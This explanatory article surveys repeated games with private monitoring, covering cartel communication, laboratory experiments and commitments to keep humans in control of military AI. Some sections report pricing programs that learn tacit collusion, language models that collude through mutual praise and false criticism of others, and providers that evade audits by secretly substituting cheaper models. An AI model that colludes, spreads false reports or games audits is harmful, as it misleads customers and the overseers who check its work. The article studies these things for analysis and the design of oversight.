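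| Periods between reports | Penalty | Average loss per period from false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.100 |
| 2 | 10 | 0.050 |
| 3 | 100 | 0.033 |
| 5 | 10,000 | 0.020 |

The loss falls because a single penalty deters defection in every period of the block. The player doesn't gain by defecting more often either, because each further defection earns another 0.5 but makes the penalty six times as likely.

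Waiting requires the players to be more patient, because a penalty cannot exceed the value of the rest of the relationship. A penalty of 100 requires an effective horizon of at least about 100 periods, and a penalty of 10,000 requires a horizon a hundred times longer. For long blocks, counting the bad signals requires much smaller penalties than this all-or-nothing rule, as the earlier example of review strategies showed.

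Delay also helps only if the players remain unsure whether a penalty will follow. If the partner announced a good signal after the first period, no penalty could follow in that block, and the player could safely defect until the block ended. As with review strategies, withholding reports until the end of the block prevents this if signals are independent, but may not if they are correlated. *Folk theorem with communication* (Obara, 2009) extended delayed reporting to correlated signals. The theorem's condition holds in almost all games with more than two players, and in some with two.

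Compte proved that three or more patient players can reach any feasible payoffs that are better for everyone than a stage-game equilibrium. Compte also proved a less general result for two players, who can almost always come close to an efficient outcome.

### Making honesty strictly better

Reports let the players agree on when to punish. But a player whose own payoff does not depend on their report is indifferent between telling the truth and lying, so a slight grudge against a rival could make them lie. The players' cooperation is therefore fragile in the same way as a belief-free equilibrium.

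McLean, Obara and Postlewaite (2024), in *Uniformly Strict Equilibrium for Repeated Games with Private Monitoring and Communication*, study equilibria in which, after every history of public messages, a player loses at least some fixed amount η by choosing a different action, or by changing their messages in a way that affects future payoffs. They prove a folk theorem for such equilibria under conditions on how actions and reporting rules affect the players' combined messages.

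The other players can give a player a strict reason to be honest by comparing its report with their own and rewarding agreement. If signals are correlated, a player who has seen a bad signal thinks it more likely that the others have too, so it prefers to report a bad signal. This cannot work if signals are conditionally independent, because a player's own signal then doesn't help it predict the others' reports, and it prefers the same report whether its signal was good or bad.

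Strictness can also limit how severely the group can punish. A player being punished must lose by departing from the punishment, and in some games this raises the lowest payoff the others can impose. This problem does not arise in the standard game if η is at most 0.5, because a player who cooperates during mutual defection already loses 0.5. Matsushima and Kandori had also considered strict rewards for honesty, but in their folk theorem the rewards shrink to zero as payoffs approach the harshest punishments.

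### When players need to talk

Sugaya's folk theorem shows that very patient players can usually cooperate without talking. In *Communication and cooperation in repeated games*, Awaya and Krishna (2019) ask whether communication helps players whose patience is limited. They hold the discount factor fixed and vary the signals. They note that under perfect or public monitoring, talk does not change what players can achieve in equilibrium if a public lottery is available. Matsushima and Kandori had shown that talk was sufficient for cooperation in their setting, but not that it was necessary.

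One of Awaya and Krishna's examples uses the standard game with all payoffs doubled. Two analysts investigate the same question, whose answer is equally likely to be yes or no. An analyst who works finds the right answer with probability 99.5 percent, while one who shirks does no better than a coin toss.

Each analyst finds "yes" half the time, whatever the other does. An analyst's findings therefore contain no evidence about the other's effort, and without communication both shirk in every period, however patient they are. (Sugaya's theorem does not apply, because it requires each player's signals to respond to the other's actions.) But when they compare answers, they disagree 1 percent of the time if both worked and 50 percent of the time if one shirked. Disagreement is then a public signal with α = 0.01 and β = 0.5. The formula for public signals implies that the analysts can each get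 0.99 in the standard game if δ is at least about 0.51.

The analysts also have a strict incentive to report honestly. An analyst who has worked and found "yes" expects the other to report "yes" with 99 percent probability, so lying would almost certainly cause a disagreement. No report gives an analyst who has shirked more than a 50 percent chance of agreement.

Communication fails if the correlation changes in the opposite direction. In another of their examples, the players' signals nearly always agree when both defect and are independent otherwise. A player can then defect and report the result of a coin toss. Together, its reports and its partner's signals look exactly as they would if it had cooperated and told the truth, so no punishment can deter it, and cooperation is impossible with or without communication.

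Players can sometimes cooperate without talking even when a player's own signals show nothing about the other's conduct. In Awaya and Krishna's version of rock-paper-scissors, two players get 10 each if they choose the same move, and otherwise one gets 11 and the other 0. After they match, both see the same randomly chosen move, and each plays that move next. A player who deviates for the extra 1 loses this shared signal and no longer knows what its partner will do. Cooperation without talk is an equilibrium whenever δ is at least 3/11.

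### Stigler's cartel with and without talk

Two firms in Stigler's market are in a similar position to the analysts. Awaya and Krishna (2014), in *On Tacit versus Explicit Collusion*, assume that the firms' sales move closely together when they charge similar prices and less closely when one undercuts the other. This can happen if buyers' costs of travelling to or searching for another seller vary from month to month. When prices are equal, these changes affect both firms alike. After a secret price cut, many buyers switch to the cheaper firm in months when switching is easy and stay where they are when it is hard, so one firm's sales become a poor predictor of the other's.

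In the equilibrium with talk, both firms charge the monopoly price and report each period whether their sales were high or low. They do this until their reports disagree, then switch permanently to competitive prices. A firm that cuts its price sells more than usual, so it does best to raise the threshold above which it reports high sales. Even then, its report often fails to match its rival's.

To find an upper limit on what firms can earn without communicating, Awaya and Krishna consider a firm that permanently cuts its price. The rival sees only its own sales and can react only to them. If those sales are so noisy that the cut hardly changes their distribution, the rival's future prices hardly change either, and the price cutter keeps most of its gain. This limit depends on how noisy each firm's sales are, while profits with communication depend on how closely the two firms' sales move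 together. Pai, Roth and Ullman's limit, which is based on differential privacy, applies with or without communication, so it cannot distinguish the two cases.

In their numerical example, δ is 0.7 and the correlation between the logarithms of the firms' sales is 0.95 when prices are equal.

| | Average profit per firm |
|---|---|
| Competitive prices | 3,200 |
| Upper limit for silent firms as noise grows without bound | 3,375 |
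| Equilibrium with sales reports | 3,524 |
| Monopoly prices throughout | 3,600 |

With reports, the firms obtain 81 percent of the possible gain from collusion, compared with at most 44 percent in the limit without reports. They do so even though their reports disagree by chance in 10 percent of periods, which ends collusion after about ten periods on average.

The example proves that talk can raise profits, but it is a poor guide to how much talk matters in real markets. The upper limit on profits without talk falls below the profits with talk only when the standard deviation of log sales reaches about 200. At that level of noise, sales in a month one standard deviation above normal would be about 10⁸⁷ times their normal level. Awaya and Krishna acknowledge that their limit is informative only when monitoring is very poor. Firms that don't talk may earn much less than the limit, in which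 case talk would also help at ordinary levels of noise, but the theorem does not establish this.

### What cartels told each other

Many cartels have exchanged sales figures, and some recordings and internal documents survive. Harrington and Skrzypacz quote a transcript of a lysine cartel meeting in March 1994, at which Terrance Wilson of Archer Daniels Midland told the other producers that his company would charge the agreed prices if it was assured of selling 67,000 tons that year, and that he didn't care what price they charged. At a meeting the following January, his colleague Mark Whitacre reported sales of 68,334 tons, about 2 percent above the target. The members policed quantities because they could not observe the prices rivals negotiated privately with industrial buyers.

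Cartels often checked these reports, so they were more than cheap talk. The citric acid cartel hired an international accounting firm to audit its members' sales. *Information exchange in cartels* (Awaya and Krishna, 2020) mentions that the Swiss consulting firm AC-Treuhand audited the lysine producers, and that the sorbates cartel checked reported sales against the export figures that firms gave their governments. These checks show that members valued information about each other's sales, but not that unverified reports would have been enough.

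A firm that must compensate the others when it exceeds its quota has a reason to understate its sales. In 2007, Harrington and Skrzypacz assumed that all the firms see the true figures, and noted that the incentive to report truthfully needed further study. Their 2011 paper studied explicit communication, again with payments between firms. Producers of citric acid and sodium gluconate made such payments through sales to one another.

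Reports can also prevent price wars when nobody has cheated. *Cheap talk, monitoring and collusion* (Spector 2019) studies firms whose true sales become public only after a delay. If market shares shift unexpectedly, firms that immediately exchange sales figures can reallocate shares instead of starting a price war, even though nobody can verify the figures yet.

The Sugar Institute, a trade association of American sugar refiners before the Second World War, used communication more broadly. In a 2001 study of the refiners' weekly meetings, based on internal documents, David Genesove and Wallace Mullin found that the Institute standardized the terms of sale, which made secret discounts easier to spot, but did not fix prices or output. The refiners used the meetings to interpret their rules and decide whether someone had cheated. Cheating occurred, and the response was usually limited. In Awaya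 and Krishna's equilibrium, by contrast, nobody cheats and one disagreement ends collusion permanently. The Institute's experience suggests that talking also helps firms settle disputes that a model with a fixed and fully understood agreement leaves out.

### Sharing only totals

Awaya and Krishna (2020) show that in some markets where firms earn low profits without communicating, publishing an accurate total of industry sales allows profits close to a monopoly's. Individual firms' sales can fluctuate a lot while total sales are fairly stable. If a secret price cut attracts new buyers to the market, the total rises noticeably, and all the firms can respond even though they don't know which one cut its price. This result challenges the usual view of antitrust authorities, who treat the exchange of industry totals as harmless because a total does not show which firm cut its price.

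The result depends on how total demand responds to a price cut. In Harrington and Skrzypacz's model with fixed demand, total sales would be the same whether or not anyone cheated, so firms would need each firm's sales figures.

The copper plumbing tube cartel first exchanged individual sales figures and later switched to totals compiled by the World Bureau of Metal Statistics. Awaya and Krishna's model shows how the cartel could have operated with totals alone. It doesn't explain why the members would give up the more detailed data they already had.

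### The case for secrecy

In *Maintaining Privacy in Cartels*, Sugaya and Wolitzky (2018) propose an explanation for why several cartels deliberately hid their members' figures from each other. In the isostatic graphite cartel, the members passed around a calculator and each secretly added its own sales, so that only the total was visible at the end. Producers of plasterboard and low-density polyethylene reported to intermediaries that returned only totals. These cartels were all plainly illegal, so their members were unlikely to be hiding the figures to comply with antitrust law.

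Sugaya and Wolitzky distinguish three effects of giving firms more information. It makes cheating easier to detect and helps a cartel adjust its prices to market conditions, but it also helps each firm work out when cheating would be most profitable. The blind game in the previous section relied on this third effect.

The harmful effect dominates in their main model, where each firm has lower costs in its own home market and agrees to stay out of the others' markets. The choline chloride cartel followed this pattern, with European producers leaving North America and North American producers leaving Europe. A firm notices when a rival enters its home market, so it doesn't need sales data to detect cheating, nor does it need to know about demand abroad to set its price at home.

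Suppose that raiding a rival's market once would earn a firm 15 when demand there is high and 5 when it is low, and that both are equally likely. The raid ends the agreement, which costs the raider 2 in every later period. A firm that knows nothing about demand abroad expects to gain 10, so it stays out if

2δ/(1 − δ) ≥ 10,

or δ is at least 0.83. If the rival's latest sales figures reveal that demand is high, the gain rises to 15 and δ must be at least 0.88. Sharing the figures therefore makes the agreement harder to sustain.

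Sharing data is more useful to firms if entry is hard to detect or if they need the data to set collusive prices. Sugaya and Wolitzky give examples that combine these two benefits with the risk that shared data will help firms cheat. In these examples, the best amount of disclosure rises with the firms' patience and falls as demand becomes more persistent. Patient firms are less tempted to cheat, so they can share more. When demand is persistent, last month's sales are a better guide to which rival's market would be profitable to enter this month.

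Secrecy can help firms cooperate even if demand and costs never change. An agreement may require firms to behave differently at different times, which makes cheating more tempting after some histories than after others. A firm with detailed records of past play would know when cheating was more tempting.

More precise signals cannot cause this problem if they are public and players use only public information, because the players can agree to respond to a less precise version of each signal. But a firm with private information cannot commit to ignoring the details. In other work, Sugaya and Wolitzky found that perfect monitoring is best in some standard models, including those in which firms choose outputs or set prices for differentiated products, if demand is linear.

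These conditions fit some of the differences between cartels. The lysine producers sold to the same kinds of customers at prices their rivals could not see, so they had good reason to compare sales. Firms that divide the market into territories learn less from detailed figures and risk more by sharing them. Several of the European cartels that exchanged only totals had also divided markets. Sugaya and Wolitzky found a positive statistical association between dividing markets and exchanging only totals, which they describe as weak.

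### Public audits of hidden conduct

An outside auditor can turn hidden conduct into public evidence without relying on the players' reports. *Repeated-Game Security for Restaking-Based Verifiable Inference* (Shang, Yu and Chen, 2026) models audits of companies that run AI language models for customers. A provider promises to answer queries with a particular model but can secretly substitute a cheaper one. The provider posts a bond, and a verifier reruns randomly chosen queries, publishes the results and confiscates part of the bond if the provider has cheated. Only the provider behaves strategically, because the rules for audits and penalties are fixed in advance.

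Let c be the probability of an audit, s the share of the bond that the provider loses when caught, S the current bond and Δ the saving from using the cheaper model. The usual security test asks whether

csS ≥ Δ,

so that the expected penalty is at least as large as the saving. Take a saving of 1 per period, an audit probability of 1 percent, a bond of 500 and a penalty of one fifth of the bond. The expected penalty is 0.01 × 0.2 × 500 = 1, and the provider passes the test.

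But the bond shrinks every time the provider is caught. After one detection it is 400 and the expected penalty is only 0.8, while the saving is still 1. After ten detections, the expected penalty is about 0.11. Shang and colleagues show that to deter a provider from cheating in every period, the initial expected penalty must be at least

Δ[1 + δcs/(1 − δ)].

In the example, this is 3.8 percent more than the usual test requires at δ = 0.95, and 20 percent more at δ = 0.99. Patience normally helps cooperation, but here it makes cheating more attractive because a patient provider cares more about the later periods when it has little left to lose.

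Shang and colleagues applied the model to three existing systems: EigenAI, VeriLLM and Sertn AVS. They treated each day as one period and set δ between 0.92 and 0.98, mainly because providers often leave. All three systems passed the usual test, but at δ = 0.95, constant cheating would still raise a provider's profit by an estimated 5.4 to 8.2 percent at EigenAI, 2.6 to 3.9 percent at VeriLLM and 1.5 to 2.5 percent at Sertn AVS. They calculated these figures from prices and system rules, so the figures do not show that any provider has cheated.

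One paper proposes auditing providers more often after suspicious results, basing penalties on reputation and releasing deposits gradually. In simulations, these measures reduced the profit from cheating by 31 to 54 percent. The paper also tests whether audits can detect a provider substituting one model for another, using nine pairs of open models with between 0.5 and 14 billion parameters. The signal was generally stronger when the substitute was much cheaper to run than the promised model, which is also when the provider saves most by cheating.

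Confiscating the whole bond after one detection would close the gap completely, because a cheater could never continue with a smaller bond. In the basic model, honest providers would lose nothing, because audits never flag honest work as cheating. But with even a small false-alarm rate, an honest provider that stayed long enough would lose its whole bond.

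## What people and learning programs do in experiments

Experimenters, unlike historians of cartels, can set the error rates and record every action. They can check whether people cooperate when an equilibrium allows it, and whether those people punish as the equilibrium requires. The probability that the game continues after each round serves as the discount factor.

### Does cooperation survive noisy signals?

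An early experiment suggested that it does not. In *Collusion with secret price cuts*, Feinberg and Snyder (2002) had 16 students play as pairs of competing firms. Each student chose a collusive price, a slightly lower undercutting price, or a punishment price that left both firms with nothing. The firms earned 75 cents each if both colluded and 25 cents each if both undercut. If one undercut while the other colluded, the first earned 100 cents and the second nothing. Apart from the punishment price, these are the payoffs of the standard game on a different scale.

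The students saw only their own earnings, and in two rounds a demand shock reduced everyone's earnings to zero. The experimenters announced each shock afterwards to eight of the students, who could then work out whether a rival had undercut them. The other eight knew only that shocks would hit roughly 10 to 15 percent of rounds. Both groups played 18 rounds, after which the game continued with probability two thirds.

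Students chose the collusive price 68 percent of the time when the experimenters announced the shocks and 21 percent of the time when they did not. In all four pairs in the second group, the students gradually began to undercut each other. They earned an average of 25.8 cents a round, compared with 39.5 cents in an earlier game where they saw each other's prices. Yet Feinberg and Snyder calculate that the threat of a single round of punishment would have been enough to sustain collusion.

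The collapse is surprising because these students did not face the hardest part of Stigler's problem. If both firms charge the collusive price and a shock occurs, both earn nothing. If one firm undercuts the other, it knows the other earned nothing. Either way, both firms know that at least one of them has seen a bad signal, so they can agree on when to punish. But with only four pairs in each group, a few uncooperative students could have produced much of the difference.

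Cooperation did not collapse in a larger experiment, even when signals were truly private. In *The Impact of Monitoring in Infinitely Repeated Games*, Aoyagi, Bhaskar and Fréchette (2015) had 206 people in New York play a prisoner's dilemma with g = l = 0.36 and a continuation probability of 0.9. One group saw their partners' actions. In the other two, each action produced a signal that was independently wrong 10 percent of the time. Under public monitoring both players saw both signals, and under private monitoring each saw only the signal about their partner. The table covers the last four games of each session, when players had some experience.

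| Monitoring | Players | Cooperation in the first round | Cooperation in all rounds | Both chose the same action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 66 | 65% | 46% | 72% |
| Public | 68 | 73% | 58% | 71% |
| Private | 72 | 61% | 46% | 66% |

Players with private signals cooperated as often as those who saw everything. Over all rounds, cooperation rates under public and private monitoring did not differ by a statistically significant amount. Players with private signals also coordinated to some extent. After the first round, partners chose the same action about 12 percentage points more often than if they had chosen independently.

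After each game, the experimenters showed both players the full history of actions and signals, and everyone then moved on to a new partner. Players could therefore learn how often a bad signal had been a false alarm and how other people responded to one, which members of a cartel can rarely do.

Kayaba, Matsushima and Toyama (2019), in *Accuracy and Retaliation in Repeated Games with Imperfect Private Monitoring*, varied the accuracy of private signals in a game played by 224 students in Tokyo, with g = l = 0.22 and a continuation probability of 29/30. The half whose signals were correct 90 percent of the time cooperated in 84.5 percent of their choices, compared with 59.8 percent for the half whose signals were correct 70 percent of the time.

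When signals were 90 percent accurate in both experiments, the Tokyo students cooperated nearly twice as often as the New York players. The Tokyo students had less to gain by defecting, and their games were designed to last three times as long on average. These differences may matter more than whether signals are private, although the experiments also had different participants and instructions.

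A little noise does not always reduce cooperation. In *Slow to Anger and Fast to Forgive* (Fudenberg, Rand and Dreber 2012), 384 participants played games with a continuation probability of 7/8, and a computer sometimes reversed a player's move. Partners saw the resulting move, so monitoring was public, but they did not see the intended move and had to guess whether a defection was deliberate. When g was one third, participants cooperated 78 percent of the time without errors, 82 percent with an error rate of 1/16, and 59 percent with an error rate of 1/8.

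Fudenberg and colleagues also varied the temptation to defect, g, while keeping the error rate at 1/8. Players cooperated 32 percent of the time when g was 2, where permanent defection is the only equilibrium, and 49 to 61 percent of the time when g was between one third and 1, where cooperative equilibria exist. Colin Camerer and colleagues repeated the experiment in 2016 and found a statistically significant effect in the same direction, according to a catalogue of replications by FORRT, a group that promotes reproducible research.

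Cooperation is more fragile when partners change every round. Players then see only what happens in their own pairs. In an experiment by John Duffy and Jack Ochs, cited by Aoyagi and colleagues, people in groups of 6 and 14 could not sustain cooperation under these conditions, even when an equilibrium allowed it.

### Do people punish harder when the evidence is weaker?

Olszewski's belief-free strategy, which depends only on the last signal, requires a stronger response to bad signals when signals are less accurate, because a defection then has less effect on the probability of a bad one. We can measure the response by the *retaliation rate*, which is the probability of cooperating after a good signal minus the probability after a bad one. When g and l are equal, the strategy requires a rate of

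g / [δ(β − α)(1 + g)].

The observed rates in the table are averages of individual players' rates. Pooling all the choices would exaggerate retaliation, because cooperative players tend to receive more good signals.

| Experiment and monitoring | Required rate | Observed rate |
|---|---|---|
| New York, perfect | 0.292 | 0.354 |
| New York, public, 90% accurate | 0.365 | 0.249 |
| New York, private, 90% accurate | 0.365 | 0.295 |
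| Tokyo, private, 90% accurate | 0.235 | 0.297 |
| Tokyo, private, 70% accurate | 0.470 | 0.247 |

In both experiments, players retaliated more when their signals were more accurate, the opposite of what the strategy requires. The consequences were largest for the Tokyo students with poor signals. Against a partner who retaliated at their average rate, a player who defected gained 0.22 immediately and lost only about 0.12 in the next round, so defecting was profitable. With the more accurate signals, the loss was about 0.28, which made cooperating the better choice.

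One explanation is that people punish according to how likely it is that their partner defected, which would lead them to retaliate less when signals are poor. Suppose a partner cooperates 80 percent of the time. After a bad signal, the chance that the partner defected is 69 percent if signals are 90 percent accurate, but only 37 percent if they are 70 percent accurate. In a survey after their experiment, many of Fudenberg and colleagues' participants reported giving a partner the benefit of the doubt after a first defection. In a belief-free equilibrium, by contrast, punishment depends only on what is needed to deter defection, regardless of how likely it is that the partner defected.

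The evidence from New York is less clear than it looks in the table. In the second round alone, the order was reversed, with rates of 0.18 under perfect monitoring and 0.31 under private monitoring, though the difference was not statistically significant. The retaliation rate also does not measure how long a punishment lasts. The next table shows how often players with private signals in New York cooperated, depending on what they had done and seen in the previous round. The last two columns give the rates that the belief-free strategies require at the same payoffs and error rates.

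| Own last action and signal | Observed | Two-state strategy | Last-signal strategy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperated, good signal | 92% | 100% | 100% |
| Cooperated, bad signal | 47% | 95% | 63% |
| Defected, good signal | 35% | 5% | 100% |
| Defected, bad signal | 11% | 0% | 63% |

The two-state strategy does not match how people played. People who had been cooperating were about ten times as likely to defect after a bad signal as it requires, and people who had been defecting were about six times as likely to return to cooperation after a good one. The last-signal strategy does not match either, because people's choices depended heavily on their own earlier actions.

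This persistence made punishment harsher than the retaliation rate alone suggests. Against a partner who started by cooperating and then followed the observed rates, always cooperating would earn 0.70 per round and always defecting 0.45. Cooperation could therefore earn more than defection in New York even though the retaliation rate was below the required level. But these rates average over very different people, including some who always defected, so a particular partner might have given a much stronger or weaker incentive to cooperate.

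### Which strategies do people use?

Researchers usually infer which strategies players use by listing possible strategies and estimating what mixture of them best explains the players' choices, allowing for occasional mistakes. The method cannot find a strategy that is not on the list.

Aoyagi and colleagues estimated that 27 percent of players always defected under private monitoring. Another 20 percent kept a score that started at zero, rose by one after a good signal, fell by one after a bad signal, and stayed between −2 and 2. They cooperated whenever the score was not negative. This resembles a review strategy with a very short memory. About 10 percent cooperated until they had three bad rounds in a row, then defected permanently. Under perfect monitoring, the most common cooperative strategies were *tit-for-tat*, which copies the partner's last action, and permanent punishment after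 a single defection.

The estimates suggest that noise makes people more lenient. About half of the players with private signals used strategies that could overlook a single bad signal, compared with a third under perfect monitoring. In the final version of their study, published in 2019, Aoyagi and colleagues also concluded that strategies were more lenient and more complex under imperfect monitoring.

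Fudenberg and colleagues found a similar pattern with public signals. In the games with an error rate of 1/8 and a cooperative equilibrium, people continued to cooperate in 63 to 77 percent of rounds immediately after a partner's first defection, compared with 13 to 42 percent in games without errors. The most common cooperative strategies waited for two or three defections before punishing, some for a round or two and others permanently. After cooperation had broken down, people tried to restore it in 18 to 33 percent of the following rounds, compared with 6 to 28 percent without errors.

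Leniency and forgiveness were often profitable. In the games with cooperative equilibria, cooperative strategies earned more than uncooperative ones, although a substantial number of people still always defected. Fudenberg and colleagues also had participants divide money with a stranger, to see whether generosity explained the results. They concluded that people were lenient and forgiving mainly for strategic reasons.

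Kayaba and colleagues question whether people wait for a second bad signal before punishing. They added many strategies that respond randomly to the last signal to the list of candidates, most of which earlier studies had left out. These strategies accounted for 53 percent of the Tokyo students with accurate signals and 59 percent of those with poor ones. Strategies that also used earlier signals accounted for 38 and 21 percent, respectively. Someone who ignores half of all bad signals at random can look much like someone who waits for a second one, so estimates of how far back people look depend partly on which strategies are included.

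Few of the Tokyo students who randomized did so at the rates a belief-free equilibrium requires. Strategies with roughly the right retaliation rate accounted for 13 percent of students with accurate signals and 5 percent of those with poor ones. Kayaba and colleagues reported the same mismatch in the 2020 published version. Students also did not use longer memories when signals got worse, which they would have done if they had been using review strategies to compensate.

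### Pricing algorithms

Programs can learn to punish without being given any game theory. *Algorithmic collusion with imperfect monitoring* (Calzolari, Calvano and colleagues, 2021) simulated two firms in a version of Green and Porter's market. Each firm had a program that set its output using *Q-learning*, a method of learning by trial and error. The program kept a table that estimated the long-run profit from each level of output after each possible market price in the previous period. Each period it chose either the output with the highest estimate or one at random, then updated the table with the result. The share of random choices fell from 100 percent at the start to 37 percent after 250,000 periods and about 2 percent after a million.

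Demand was high or low with equal probability. If both firms produced the collusive output of 75, the price was 160 or 140. If one secretly raised its output to 95, the price was 140 or 120. At a price of 140, the other firm therefore could not tell whether its rival had cheated. With δ = 0.95, each firm could earn 11,250 per period from full collusion, compared with 10,000 from competition.

Over 1,000 simulated runs, the programs learned to collude partially, although nobody had instructed them to and they could not communicate. A low price, whether caused by cheating or weak demand, set off a price war that was harsh at first and faded over several periods. Profits fell as the price became a less reliable guide to the rival's output. Although the programs' memory held only the last price, they behaved very much like Green and Porter's firms.

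Both programs saw the same price, so the monitoring was public. Whether programs could learn to cooperate with private signals therefore remains an open question. Both programs used the same learning method, and it typically took hundreds of thousands of periods before their behavior stabilized. Calzolari and colleagues note that firms often train such programs before using them and that programs using other methods learn faster. In a market with very frequent trading, such as foreign exchange, even millions of periods might take only a few weeks.

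### Language models that gossip

Unlike Q-learning programs, language models can read a description of a game and reason about it before they play. In *Talk, Judge, Cooperate*, Zhu, Lin and colleagues (2026) tested eight of them in a donation game, instructing each to pursue its own long-term interest. In each round, a donor decides whether to give up some of its own payoff so that a recipient gains more than the donor loses. The same two models never meet again, so the recipient cannot return the favor.

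When only the recipient saw what the donor did, six of the eight language models never donated. GPT-4o Mini donated 36 percent of the time and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite 8 percent. When recipients could send a public message about the donor after each round, donation rates rose to between 60 and 100 percent in games with no fixed end. Models donated less to a player that always refused, as messages about it spread. Most models also earned more than a pair of players that never donated, praised each other and spread false criticism of everyone else.

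Zhu and colleagues call the version without gossip "private monitoring", but unlike in Stigler's market, the recipient sees exactly what the donor did and everyone else sees nothing. Their experiment is closer to the reporting arrangement among three firms, where an accusation affects only the other firms' payoffs. A recipient will never meet the donor again and so has little reason either to lie or to tell the truth.

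Cooperation fell sharply when Zhu and colleagues replaced each message with an unexplained 0 or 1. Several models cooperated less than they had with full messages even after learning that 1 was good and 0 was bad. Words can convey both what a donor did and what behavior the group expects.

Each model made only four decisions as a donor per run, with five runs for each setting. The results therefore show how models respond to a description of a long relationship, but are weak evidence of what they would do after hundreds of rounds of noisy signals. All eight models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may behave differently.

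### From students to companies and governments

Unlike cartel records, the experiments can isolate the effect of monitoring. Aoyagi and colleagues kept expected payoffs and game lengths the same and changed only what players saw.

But the participants had advantages that companies and governments often lack. They knew the payoffs, the error rates and the probability that the game would continue, and they could start again with a new partner if cooperation failed. A company that misreads a rival may end up in a price war that lasts for years. Its decisions also involve people with different interests and degrees of patience, while each laboratory participant decided alone. The stakes in the experiments were also small, with average earnings of about $33 in New York.

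In other ways, real organizations have an easier task. Unlike the New York or Tokyo players, they can negotiate beforehand, ask for explanations and hire auditors. They can also learn a particular partner's habits over decades. It is therefore hard to say whether organizations would cooperate more or less than players do in the laboratory.

List and Price (2005), in *Conspiracies and Secret Price Discounts in the Marketplace*, ran an experiment with traders in an existing marketplace and found that noise weakened collusion. Sellers who could conspire and saw each other's contract prices charged considerably more than the competitive price. When they received only imperfect signals of those prices, the results fell between competition and collusion with full information.

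The strategies people use in experiments may carry over less well to real markets. Kayaba and colleagues point out that long or permanent punishments are prominent in real cartels, but few of their students used them. A student who punishes for a long time gives up most of the remaining earnings from that game and has no later rivals to warn, whereas a company may accept a long price war partly to warn other competitors against cheating.

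## Does the model fit promises to keep humans in control?

A *human-control commitment* is a promise by a state or firm that a human, not an automated system, will make a specified class of decisions. It resembles a cartel agreement in some ways. Two rival armies may both be safer if people decide when to fire, but each could react faster by secretly leaving the decision to software, and neither can see inside the other's command centers. Whether the theory applies depends on what the parties have promised and whether the model's assumptions hold for them.

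### What states have promised

The clearest commitment concerns nuclear weapons. Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima in November 2024 and affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", according to the White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024). The Chinese foreign ministry's account, which appears in Pekingnology's *Chinese, U.S. readouts of Xi-Biden meeting in Lima*, has nearly the same sentence. Neither account gives either side a way to check on the other. Both cover only the decision to use the weapons, not the warning systems a leader would rely on when making it.

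When Donald Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen in November 2026, they agreed to keep humans involved in military uses of AI beyond nuclear weapons. The US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, described the agreement in two ways, both reported in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). He said that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, and also that no "major military operation" should begin without a human being involved. A system that shoots down incoming missiles by itself would break the first version but probably not the second. Both versions require only that a human be involved, which is less than requiring a human to make the decision. Neither government has explained how the agreement will work, according to Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026).

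At an earlier summit in Washington that September, Xi urged safeguards to keep AI under human control while Trump resisted curbs, according to The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026). The two governments did agree to hold what the White House calls a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", "super intelligence" being the Trump administration's term for AI, according to Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). They also agreed to set up a channel for AI-related incidents and sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their militaries, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026). These arrangements let the two sides talk but don't settle which decisions a human must make.

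Members of a United Nations convention on conventional weapons have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014. In 2023 they asked a group of experts to draft, by consensus, elements of a possible agreement and report to a conference in 2026, without deciding whether the agreement would be binding. National rules are often looser than the phrase "human control" suggests. The 2023 version of the US Defense Department's Directive 3000.09 requires weapons to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It does not require a person to approve every strike, and the department can rewrite it without consulting other countries.

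### What companies have promised

On September 29, 2026, Trump and executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) quotes much of the text, which sets out four "layers of controls and audits" for companies that train and deploy the most advanced models. The companies agreed on dates in December. The table combines the four layers with the deadlines in Stan's *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (2026).

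| Layer | Deadline |
|---|---|
| Internal controls that monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended | Plan by December 31, 2026; minimum standards by January 31, 2027 |
| An internal team that checks whether the controls work | December 31, 2026 |
| An independent external auditor or evaluator | Hired by December 31, 2026; no date for finishing the work |
| An independent board committee that receives the reports | Aim to meet by January 31, 2027 |

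The last deadline is worded more weakly than the others. The companies "will aim to" have the committee meet by then, according to the White House statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*.

None of the four layers reserves a decision for a human. A company could let software decide when to release a new model and still keep its promise, as long as it had the controls, the team, the auditor and the committee. The accord commits companies to oversight. It could also support a promise to keep humans in control, since an auditor already inside a company could check who made certain decisions, but the companies would have to make that promise separately.

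### Would anyone gain by cheating?

In the standard game, a player gains by defecting, whatever the other player does. This is doubtful for nuclear launches. A government that automated the decision would risk starting a nuclear war through a software error, so it might keep humans in charge even if its rival did not. It would then lose nothing by promising to do so, and would keep the promise without any threat of punishment. Bessent's remark that the Shenzhen agreement has "nothing to do with competition" is consistent with this interpretation.

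A government might also want to keep humans in charge only as long as it believes its rival is doing the same. This is a stag hunt, where the players need reassurance more than deterrence. The prisoner's dilemma fits better where seconds matter, as in missile defense, drone combat and cyberattacks. It also fits companies whose staff review the work of AI agents, because review costs money and slows the agents down.

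If there is a temptation to break the promise, the promise will hold only if the gain is small compared with the value of the future relationship. In peacetime the gain probably is small, because a faster chain of command brings little benefit. But in a crisis, the few minutes saved could decide a battle. Rotemberg and Saloner made a similar point about cartels, whose members are most tempted to cheat when demand is high. The threat of punishment has to be strong enough to deter cheating when the temptation is greatest, so a calculation based on the average day will overstate how safe the promise is.

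The temptation to break the promise is also likely to grow. In the models, players face the same stage game in every period. But as software gets better at a task than its supervisors, keeping a person in the loop means giving up more, so a promise that both sides can easily keep this year may be hard to keep in five years.

### Will the relationship last?

The rivalry between the United States and China has no set end date, and neither does the competition between AI companies. This is the model's best-fitting premise, though there are two complications.

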